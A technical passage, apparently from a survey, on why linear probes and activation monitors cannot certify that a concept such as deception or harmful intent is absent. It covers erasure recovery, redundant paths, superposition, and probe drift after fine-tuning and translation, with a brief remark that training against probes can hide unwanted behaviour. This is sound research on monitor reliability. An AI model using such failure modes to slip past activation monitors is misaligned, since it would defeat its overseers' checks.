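The patched activation has the probe reading of h_s and is otherwise identical to h_t. Unlike steering, this test does not require an arbitrary choice of strength, because the new reading comes from h_s, which the model produced itself.

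Good pairs can be hard to write. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) changed the gender of Spanish nouns, such as "programador" (programmer). The article and the adjective had to change too, so the team wrote a program that uses each sentence's grammatical structure to alter every word that depends on the noun. A pair for deception would be even harder to write, since a deceptive situation usually differs from an honest one in many ways.

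### Consequences for a certificate of absence

If the model does not use what the probe reads, a verified bound on the probe's output does not constrain the model's behaviour. Suppose a verifier proved that a probe for phrase starts stays below its threshold at BERT's last layer for every sentence in a region. This would put no useful limit on the words BERT predicts, since removing all linearly readable information about phrase starts left its word-prediction accuracy at 94%.

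The opposite failure is more dangerous. The model may use the concept through a path that the probe does not read, so that its behaviour depends on the concept while the reading stays low. The earlier two-neuron network, whose output h₁ + h₂ is the distance between its two inputs, shows that all three causal tests can miss this. Suppose the researcher tests the probe on h₁ using only inputs of the kind it was trained on, where x₁ is at least as large as x₂:

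- **Removal:** At the input (0.9, 0.1), setting h₁ to zero changes the output from 0.8 to 0.
- **Addition:** Adding 0.3 to h₁ raises the output by 0.3.
- **Swapping:** Copying h₁ from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4) changes the output from 0 to 0.8.

The probe passes every test, and the model does use h₁. Yet at the input (0, 1), the probe reads 0 even though the concept is present and the model's output is 1. A successful causal test shows that at least one path from the concept to the output runs through the probe's direction, but the certificate requires that every path does.

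Real models also have more than one path. When Elazar and colleagues used a linear edit to remove 12-class part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had presumably rebuilt the property from information the edit left in place. Liu and Chen searched for a direction to swap that was at right angles to the one an ordinary search had found. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still produced 2,232 successful swaps.

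A more relevant test would reverse the swap by keeping the probe's reading fixed and swapping everything else. The edited activation is then h_s − (w·h_s − w·h_t)w, which has the reading of h_t and otherwise matches h_s. If the output still changes to the other input's answer, the concept has another path to the output. If it never changes, that is evidence for a single path, but only on the pairs tested. In the two-neuron network, h₂ is zero on all the researcher's inputs, so this test would reveal no problem either.

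Redundancy can also hide a path that the model does use. If two units u and v both carry the concept and later layers take max(u, v), removing either one may leave the output unchanged.

The probe may also read the concept more accurately than the model does. In the example with the activation (s + n, n), let s be −1 and n be 2. The concept is absent and the probe correctly reads −1, but the first number is 1, the same as when the concept is present without noise. Later layers that read only this number will respond as if the concept were present. A proof that the probe's reading stays below 0 would then correctly show that the concept is absent, but would be misleading about the model's behaviour.

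### Damage and unnatural activations

An edit to an activation should change the concept's encoding completely and leave everything else unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the first requirement completeness, and researchers usually call the second selectivity. Amini and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to ensure that an edit changes only the intended property.

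This can be a serious problem. To remove grammatical roles, amnesic probing projected 738 directions out of activations with only 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two newer ones that need only 41 directions.

| Method of removing grammatical roles | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
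|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With the original method, removing random directions lowered accuracy even more than removing grammatical roles did, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The newer methods do provide such evidence, but they reduce the estimated effect from 85 percentage points to 15 or 7.

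Even a small edit can damage other computation that shares the concept's direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), about 88% of the signal for one kind of failure on medical questions overlapped with computation needed for the task. Erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

The other main objection is that editing activations may produce ones the model never would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside it, 1.41r from the centre. The same problem arises for almost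 any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations in practice.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the difference could also activate pathways that never operate on natural inputs, and the swap would then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen built such pathways into four language models and made sure they stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then trained a search for the direction whose swap best changed the answer. On the task with kings and queens, when the pathways were visible in the activity of individual units, they supplied more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful swaps.

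This shows that an optimised intervention will use hidden pathways if they exist, but they seem to be rare in some real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on units outside their normal range. Qwen2.5-7B may be an exception, since about 30% of successful swaps in a restricted search on subject–verb agreement depended on such units. Liu and Chen's check is also unreliable when each unit stays in its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

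The best reply to both objections is to use several interventions. Removal may damage other features, steering may push too hard, and swapping may combine values that never occur together. If all three identify the same component, one of these faults is much less likely to explain the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 27B can detect a concept injected into its activations. Disabling one component in layer 45 reduced detection more than disabling any other. Copying that component's activations from a run with an injected concept into an ordinary run also increased detection the most. The same component stood out in a version of the model modified to stop refusing requests, but no component did in the base model, which had not gone through the later stages of training. Because the two interventions agree, the component's role is unlikely to be a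 side effect of one kind of edit. Other routes remain possible, because each intervention acted on one component at a time.

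## What survives when a concept is erased linearly?

A verified bound limits the output of one probe. Linear erasure is a much harder test, because it edits the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. If the concept survives even when every linear probe fails, a low output from one probe cannot show that the concept is absent. Researchers developed erasure mainly to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender, and to find out what a model uses, as in amnesic probing. Their attempts to recover erased attributes show how much of a concept linear probes can miss.

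### Removing one direction at a time

Amnesic probing removed each property by fitting one linear classifier after another and projecting out each one's direction, a method called iterative null-space projection. For a classifier with weights w, the projection replaces each activation h with

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

This sets w·h to zero for every input. (The null space of w is the set of directions at right angles to it.)

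One round is often not enough, because the best detector may not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In the earlier example with the activation (s + n, n), where s is 1 or −1 depending on the concept and n is noise, the best detector had weights of (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two numbers, s + 2n, from which a second classifier can still predict the concept. Removing the second direction leaves nothing, so the edit also destroys the noise, which was unrelated to the concept.

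Erasing a concept from a real model can also remove a lot of other information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used null-space projection to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After twenty rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. Their own method needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

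### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear erasure succeeds exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. No linear predictor then has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction. A function is convex if its value at an average of points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

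Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex in the prediction. For any predictor w·h + b, the average loss on a class is therefore at least the loss at that class's average activation. If every class has the same average μ, the predictor's overall loss is at least the loss from always predicting w·μ + b, so the predictor cannot beat the best constant.

Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose a share p of inputs contain the concept, and the averages with and without it, μ₁ and μ₀, differ. At the best constant prediction under log loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the linear predictor's weights w is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁). Moving w slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

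LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, and an invertible covariance matrix, the edit reduces to

r(h) = h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)] δ,

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, a good direction for detecting it. The edit then subtracts the measured amount along δ, the direction in which the concept moves the average.

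In the example, if the concept is present half the time and the noise averages zero, δ is (2, 0) and the fraction is s/2. The activation (s + n, n) becomes (n, n), which no longer contains the concept but keeps the noise intact.

LEACE also does little damage in practice. On BERT's representations of short biographies, it reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, the guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the edit, and it does not extend to nonlinear classifiers.

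### A concept that one further layer can read

A concept can be fully present even when its classes have the same average activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and takes four equally likely values. The concept is whether h₁ and h₂ have the same sign.

| Activation | Do the signs agree? | h₁ + h₂ | relu(h₁ + h₂) + relu(−h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | 2 | 2 |
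| (−1, −1) | Yes | −2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | No | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | No | 0 | 0 |

This is a version of the XOR ("exclusive or") problem. The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the signs agree, so LEACE would leave these activations unchanged. Logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every input a probability of 50%. But one more network layer can recover the concept perfectly by summing the outputs of two ReLU units, as the last column shows.

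As with the inputs of the earlier two-neuron network, a linear rule can still beat a guess on accuracy, which isn't a convex score, but no linear rule classifies all four points correctly.

A certificate based on the fitted probe would be worthless in this case. The probe's output is the same for every input, so a verifier could immediately prove that it stays below any higher threshold, even on inputs where the concept is present. Anyone who looked at the probe's chance-level accuracy would reject the certificate. The danger is greater when a concept has both a linear and a nonlinear part, because the probe can then test well on the linear part.

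Even a model with no hidden layers left can read the concept in the XOR example. Researchers call activations "guarded" against a family of classifiers if no member of the family can predict the concept from them. Belrose and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Ravfogel and others, note that even when activations are linearly guarded, a downstream classifier that chooses among more than two answers can leak the concept through its output probabilities to another classifier that reads them.

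The XOR points show how softmax can reveal a linearly guarded concept. Suppose a three-way classifier gives its answers the scores h₁ + h₂, −h₁ − h₂ and 0. It converts these to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The third answer's probability is 1/3 when the signs differ and about 0.12 when they agree, so this probability alone reveals the concept. This does not contradict the theorem, because softmax is nonlinear. Language models also end in a softmax over many possible tokens, so a concept guarded linearly at the last layer may still affect the model's predictions.

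### What nonlinear classifiers recover

In real networks, nonlinear classifiers recover much of what LEACE hides from linear ones. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. They tested 85 combinations of an attribute to erase and a task to preserve. On the data used for fitting, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The linear probes exceeded 0.5 because the averages were estimated on a finite sample, but the neural networks would still recover much of the erased information even with unlimited data.

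Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found similar results for text and images. For each erasure method, they chose settings that kept linear leakage below 10 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect prediction), then trained small neural networks to recover the concept. The networks' scores on new data were as follows.

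| Concept and data | No erasure | Null-space projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biographies of surgeons and nurses | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Background, photographs of birds | 79.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Dialect, tweets | 56.0 | 53.0 | 55.1 |
| Mention of gender or sexual orientation, online comments | 42.8 | 31.4 | 36.0 |

For gender in the biographies, LEACE made a nearly perfect linear probe nearly useless but lowered the neural network's score by less than one point.

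The injectivity theorem from an earlier section helps explain why so much information about the concept remains. For a two-valued concept, LEACE removes a single direction, so it makes two different activations identical only if they differ only along that direction. If every prompt has its own activation, most or all activations will still be distinct after the edit. The edit therefore removes little or none of the mutual information about the concept, although it eliminates the part that linear probes can use.

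### Erasing against nonlinear classifiers

Some erasure methods are designed to defeat nonlinear classifiers as well. In adversarial removal, one network is trained to predict the concept while the model learns representations that make the prediction fail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes such removal as often incomplete, citing Elazar and Goldberg (2018).

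Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried erasing concepts with kernels, which are similarity functions that implicitly represent each activation by many nonlinear features. In the XOR example, one such feature is the product h₁h₂, which is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. The method erases the concept linearly in the space of these features, then trains a network to produce ordinary activations whose features match the edited ones.

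They tested it on gender in GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers could predict gender from the vectors with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings fell to 59% on average, but a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%, whichever kernel they had used for erasure. Akbari and colleagues explain that the method protects only against linear classifiers in the kernel's feature space. A classifier that combines those features nonlinearly can recover the concept, just as an ordinary network can after LEACE.

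A more ambitious approach matches the whole distribution of activations with and without the concept, instead of only the averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection that makes the two distributions as similar as possible. They measure the difference by the distance between the two groups' averages in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel. This distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Their best version applies a form of LEACE first. The results below are for BERT's representations of biographies, with neural networks predicting both attributes.

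| Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| None (random baseline) | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Nonlinear erasure is therefore possible, but it can sharply reduce accuracy on other tasks. Bringing gender prediction close to chance lowered accuracy on occupation by about 26 percentage points, compared with 2 points for linear erasure of gender in the similar experiment by Belrose and colleagues.

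The Obliviator method of Akbari and colleagues loses less useful information because it edits the activations gradually and has a separate objective for preserving that information. The researchers trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier on the edited activations and reported the accuracy of the best one. On BERT, Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on three datasets, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. On representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, erasing gender almost completely caused only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting occupation, provided that the method could use the occupation labels. The amount of useful information lost in nonlinear erasure thus depends heavily on how a model arranges its information.

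Pont and Garth also tested Obliviator, but found a nonlinear leakage of 93.4 for gender in the biographies of surgeons and nurses. Their result probably differs because they selected settings for low linear leakage and good task performance, and so did not run the method at full strength, while Akbari and colleagues continued the erasure until nonlinear classifiers failed. This suggests that it is risky to choose an erasure by its linear leakage alone, even when the method was designed for nonlinear classifiers.

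Near-chance accuracy from every classifier tried is evidence that a concept is absent, but it does not prove it. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) delete whole components of a model's final representation and argue that this destroys the information, so no model can access it. Deleting components can destroy information, but their argument holds only if the remaining components are independent of the concept, which a classifier's failure to predict the concept does not prove. They also show that information can survive in the parts of a text that nobody edited. After developers removed "he", "she" and other explicit signs of gender from biographies, a RoBERTa model could still predict gender with more than 90% accuracy.

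Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can make a concept unrecoverable by every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method without the key would have no practical way to find what to remove. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces encryption, so the conjecture is best read as a limit on guarantees that cover all possible models.

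### Whether later layers read what remains

Recovering a concept nonlinearly is not enough to show that a model uses it, because the experiments on decodable but unused properties showed that a model may not use everything that can be recovered from it. But a linear probe's failure to find a concept still doesn't show that the concept plays no causal role in the model.

That inference requires classifiers at least as capable as the layers after the probe. Linear classifiers don't meet this requirement at almost every layer of a transformer, because the later layers contain multi-layer perceptrons, which can compute functions like the relu sum in the XOR example. Whether they do so for a particular concept has to be tested.

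Existing experiments mostly measure what a model loses when linear information is removed. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where more bits mean worse predictions.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
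| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech, LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech, an older method (SAL) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

The models depend on the information that LEACE removed, or on something else that the edit damaged. SAL also achieves linear erasure but has a larger effect, which shows how much of a drop in performance can come from damage to other information. The experiment doesn't show whether the models still used the part-of-speech information that remained in nonlinear form.

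Another of their results is more informative about what remains after erasure. They measured how much more often a classifier identified people's professions correctly for one gender than for the other. Linear erasure of gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, about two-thirds of the way back. The classifier was only a logistic regression, but it chose among many professions, and linear guardedness does not require equal accuracy for men and women within a profession.

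The refitted classifier is arguably a better analogy for a certificate of absence than the language models are. The language models' later layers had learned to use unedited activations, and the researchers did not retrain them after changing the encoding. A certificate concerns an unedited model, whose layers all trained together. If such a model encodes part of a concept nonlinearly, its later layers may well have learned to use that encoding. Belrose and colleagues also suggest that a network trained under linear erasure might learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly, but they did not test this.

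Settling the question for a given model requires measuring how its output depends on the nonlinear remainder. One way is to extend the earlier swapping test by applying LEACE to the activations of two matched inputs, swapping what remains between them, and running the later layers. If the output changes with the swap, those layers use something that linear erasure leaves behind. An unchanged output would be evidence against such use on the tested pairs, unless the edit had disabled the layers that would use the remainder. The recovery experiments in this section show that something remains to be swapped, but they do not include this test.

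### Averages over a distribution and limits over a region

Linear erasure and a verified bound also give different guarantees, and neither implies the other. Erasure guarantees that the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, over some distribution of inputs. Individual activations can still differ in any direction, and a probe can still give a very high reading on a particular input. A verified bound holds for every input in its region, regardless of how likely each input is.

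The erasure guarantee can also fail in a smaller region even when it holds exactly over the full distribution. In the XOR example, among activations with h₁ = 1, the signs agree exactly when h₂ = 1, so a linear probe that reads h₂ is perfect. Fixing h₁ lets a linear probe recover a concept that logistic regression could not detect over the full distribution. A region built from rewordings of a single prompt probably fixes many features at once.

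He and colleagues proved that when the erased attribute is associated with a task, this kind of leakage is unavoidable unless the edit also removes the linear signal for the task. Their main application is chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Suppose that 80% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of images without one, and that both kinds of image are equally common. Let the activation have two numbers, one for the lung (1 if collapsed, 0 if not) and one for the tube (1 if present, 0 if not). LEACE makes the second number constant. It also lowers the first by 0.3 for images with a tube and raises it by 0.3 for the others, which gives these values:

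| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Normal lung | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average over all images in the column | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages in the last row are equal, so the linear erasure is perfect over the whole population. But among images with the same diagnosis, the edited number perfectly separates those with a tube from those without one, because the shift that makes the overall averages equal itself carries information about the tube.

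The effect was smaller in 19,237 real X-rays but easy to detect. After applying LEACE, He and colleagues gave a classifier the true diagnosis and measured how well it distinguished images with a tube from those without one among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. For logistic regression alone, it was 0.606, down from 0.822. Some of the linear leakage came from fitting the edit on different patients. When they fitted and tested the edit on the same images, logistic regression still reached 0.564 in one diagnostic group and 0.530 in the other.

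They also designed a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It brought logistic regression to 0.502 and 0.483 when fitted and tested on the same images, but it does not keep the averages equal over the whole population. In their main test on new patients, the best classifier still reached 0.767 within diagnoses, almost the same as after ordinary LEACE.

Even a representation that is completely independent of the concept can reveal it when combined with other information. In an example from He and colleagues, W and Z are independent fair coin tosses, and only whether they differ is released. This alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly. Later layers of a transformer often have such additional information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

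A verified bound avoids this weakness because a limit that holds for every input in a region also holds in every part of that region. Pointwise bounds on linear scores can even exclude a concept that linear erasure would leave untouched. In the XOR example, proofs that h₁ + h₂ and −h₁ − h₂ never exceed 1 would rule out (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the only two points where the concept is present. But fitting a linear probe would not reveal which directions to bound, because logistic regression gives both h₁ and h₂ a weight of zero.

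## Can the concept lie in directions that the probe does not read?

A linear probe reads one direction in activation space, so a change at right angles to that direction doesn't affect its output. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the directions that every probe in a set ignores the set's probe-invisible subspace. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096-dimensional activations, so this subspace has 4,095 dimensions for one linear probe and at least 3,996 for a hundred. Ordinary training can place a concept partly or wholly in those dimensions, even without any pressure on the model to evade the probe.

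### Several directions for one concept

Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction for a concept does not show that it is the only one. Their example is refusal. Researchers can make a model refuse more or less often by moving its activations along a single direction, but the model may also encode refusal in other layers and components, or in curved shapes that nobody has identified.

Suppose two numbers in the activation, u and v, both carry a concept. In the training data, both are 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Difference-of-means and maximum-margin probes both weight them equally, so the reading is (u + v)/2, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training example correctly. In a region where u is always 0 and v can be anything from 0 to 0.9, the reading is provably at most 0.45, although v can be almost as strong as in training. If later layers take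 max(u, v), the concept can still affect the output almost as much as it did in training.

Showing that real models have such copies is harder. Sadeghi and Becker compared 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 59 of them the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best steered the model. This rules out treating a probe's weights as "the" direction of the concept, but it doesn't establish redundancy. The two directions can differ even when the signal s occurs only once, as in the earlier example with the activation (s + n, n). Better evidence comes from Liu and Chen's swapping experiments, in which they found thousands of successful swaps in Pythia-6.9B at right angles to the direction that an ordinary search had found.

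### Features that share dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature can raise or lower the output of a probe for another feature. Barez and colleagues note that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which can also happen when a model has enough neurons for every feature.

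Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose their directions are 120° apart, the concept lies along (1, 0), and at most two features are active at once. A probe that points exactly along the concept reads the first coordinate.

| Active features | Activation | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Concept at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Concept at 1, second feature at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
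| Concept at 1, second feature at 3 | (−0.5, 2.60) | −0.5 |
| Second and third features at 0.5 each | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 |

In the fourth row, the concept is fully present, but the probe's reading is lower than for an empty activation. A verifier can prove that the reading never exceeds 0.5 in any region where the second feature's strength is at least 1 and the concept's strength is at most 1.

A small network of relu units can still compute the concept's strength exactly from an activation (x, y), as max(x + |y|/√3, 0), but no linear probe can. The concept is present at the point (−0.5, 2.60) and at its mirror image (−0.5, −2.60), which comes from the concept and the third feature. It is absent at their average, (−0.5, 0), which is the last row of the table. A linear probe's output at the average of two points is the average of its outputs at those points, so a probe that detects the concept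 at both points must also detect it at their average, where it is absent.

Interference is usually much weaker in a large activation space. If feature directions in 4,096 dimensions are random, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/64. With 100 other features active at strength 1, their combined effect on the reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A concept at strength 1 would then fall below a threshold of 0.5 in about 1 case in 1,500. But if the model has a million features, activating the 100 that most oppose the concept would lower the reading by about 6. Nobody knows whether any input does this, and trained directions are unlikely to be random. Still, a probe can have a low average miss rate even if certain combinations of features hide the concept completely, and a small input region may contain only those combinations.

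*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation's values recovers the concept. People often merge the two. The paper estimates that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, enough for nonlinear methods but not for linear ones. Both estimates are rough because the constant factors in their formulas are unknown. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions that the formula gives without a constant, which would still be well under 4,096.

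They also tested linear probes on artificial activations built from known features. The probe had to predict whether one feature exceeded 0.5, and the training data left out certain combinations of features. On those combinations, the linear probe was right 83% of the time. A method that first learned the feature directions, then searched for a small set of features that explained each activation, was right 92% of the time. With the true directions supplied, the search reached about 97%. With thousands of features, the version that learned the directions was less accurate than the linear probe because the directions became too difficult to learn.

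The evidence from real models is much weaker, because linear probes have been shown to fail on new combinations only in artificial data. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and the search method 95.8%. But those tests did not withhold any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does.

### Circles and magnitudes

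Some features need more than one direction, even when nothing interferes with them. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which Barez and colleagues cite as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. The models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and editing a day's position on the circle changes their answers.

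Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1 and point a probe at Monday. It gives the following readings.

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe would identify Monday perfectly in tests. A proof that the reading stays below 0 rules out Monday, Tuesday and Sunday, but the other four days can be present at full strength. The concept "some day of the week" is harder to detect. The seven points average to the centre of the circle. If activations without a day also lie at the centre, the two classes have the same average, and by the theorem on linear erasure no linear probe that reads this plane can do better than a constant guess. A real model may also have a direction for days in general, separate from the circle.

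Csordás and colleagues (2024), whom Barez and colleagues also cite, found features that depend on magnitude. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running state, to repeat the sequences they had read. The networks stored the token at each position at its own scale instead of in its own direction. A simplified version has a single number,

h = s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.01s₃,

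where each s is 1 or −1 and stands for one of two possible tokens. All three tokens are recoverable. The sign of h gives s₁, and after subtracting s₁, the sign of the remainder gives s₂, and so on. But the correlation between h and s₃ is only about 0.01, so a linear probe for the third token would barely beat chance. A proof that h stays below −0.8 settles the first token and leaves the third completely open.

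Only the smallest networks relied entirely on magnitude. The larger ones also had linear representations, so this experiment is weak evidence about today's language models, which are far larger and have a different architecture.

A quadratic probe can detect that some day of the week is present, because it can multiply activation values and so measure the squared distance from the centre of the circle. Lee and Kondor give a reason to treat quadratic probes as the natural next step after linear ones. They consider families of probes that have a finite number of adjustable weights, contain every weighted sum of their members, and stay the same when the activations undergo any invertible linear map plus a shift. They prove that the only nonzero families of this kind are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree one. On a task about agreement between tokens, a simple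 quadratic probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC across several sizes of Pythia, so a linear probe's failure on that task would have been a poor guide to what the activations contained.

### New tasks and fine-tuned models

The direction a probe reads may also encode the concept on the probe's training data but not elsewhere. When a probe fails in a new setting, the information may have disappeared or moved to a different direction. Training a second probe in the new setting helps distinguish the two.

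Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural-network probe scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 on a dataset left out of a varied training set, and 0.35 when all its training data came from other tasks. On longer answers, the corresponding scores were 0.32, 0.03 and 0.12. In a smaller comparison that averaged two models, linear probes fitted by gradient descent scored 0.52, 0.24 and 0.26.

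Linear probes trained and tested within each new distribution still performed well. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remained and that its relation to the activations had changed. But each dataset may have its own correlates of a correct answer, and the retrained probes may have learned the new ones. In that case the original probe never read correctness. Either way, we could infer little about the new data from a bound on the original probe's output.

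The clearest evidence that a concept can move out of the directions a probe reads comes from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models to detect properties such as harmful requests and personal data, then applied the probes unchanged to modified versions of those models. Compressing the weights by storing them with fewer bits lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the weights had been compressed first. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile.

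In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining the probe on the new model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan could often repair the probe without labels, by fitting a linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's on the same unlabelled prompts and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the loss or bringing the AUROC back above 0.70. If a linear map can restore the probe's performance, the information was still present in linear form, but along a different direction.

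A probe does not always get worse when the concept's direction rotates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on new types of prompt from the same test suite as the training data, and by at most 0.053 on an independent set of prompts. In the models trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone.

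This helps with reusing a detector, but less with certifying that the concept is absent. By the half-space formula from an earlier section, if the probe's direction is off by 30°, a bound on its output can still allow more than half of the concept's maximum strength, even when the AUROC is nearly perfect.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that training a model against a fixed probe may lower the probe's score without removing the unwanted behaviour.

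### Languages and long conversations

A direction can also stop tracking a concept when the inputs change, even if the weights stay the same. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe for harmful requests on English prompts and tested it on translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. In the hard test, the harmful and harmless prompts had similar wording. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include the following AUROCs.

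| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe is close to chance in Amharic on the hard test, though on the easy test alone it would have seemed to work in every language. Poor translation does not seem to fully explain this, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored similarly on an automatic measure of quality.

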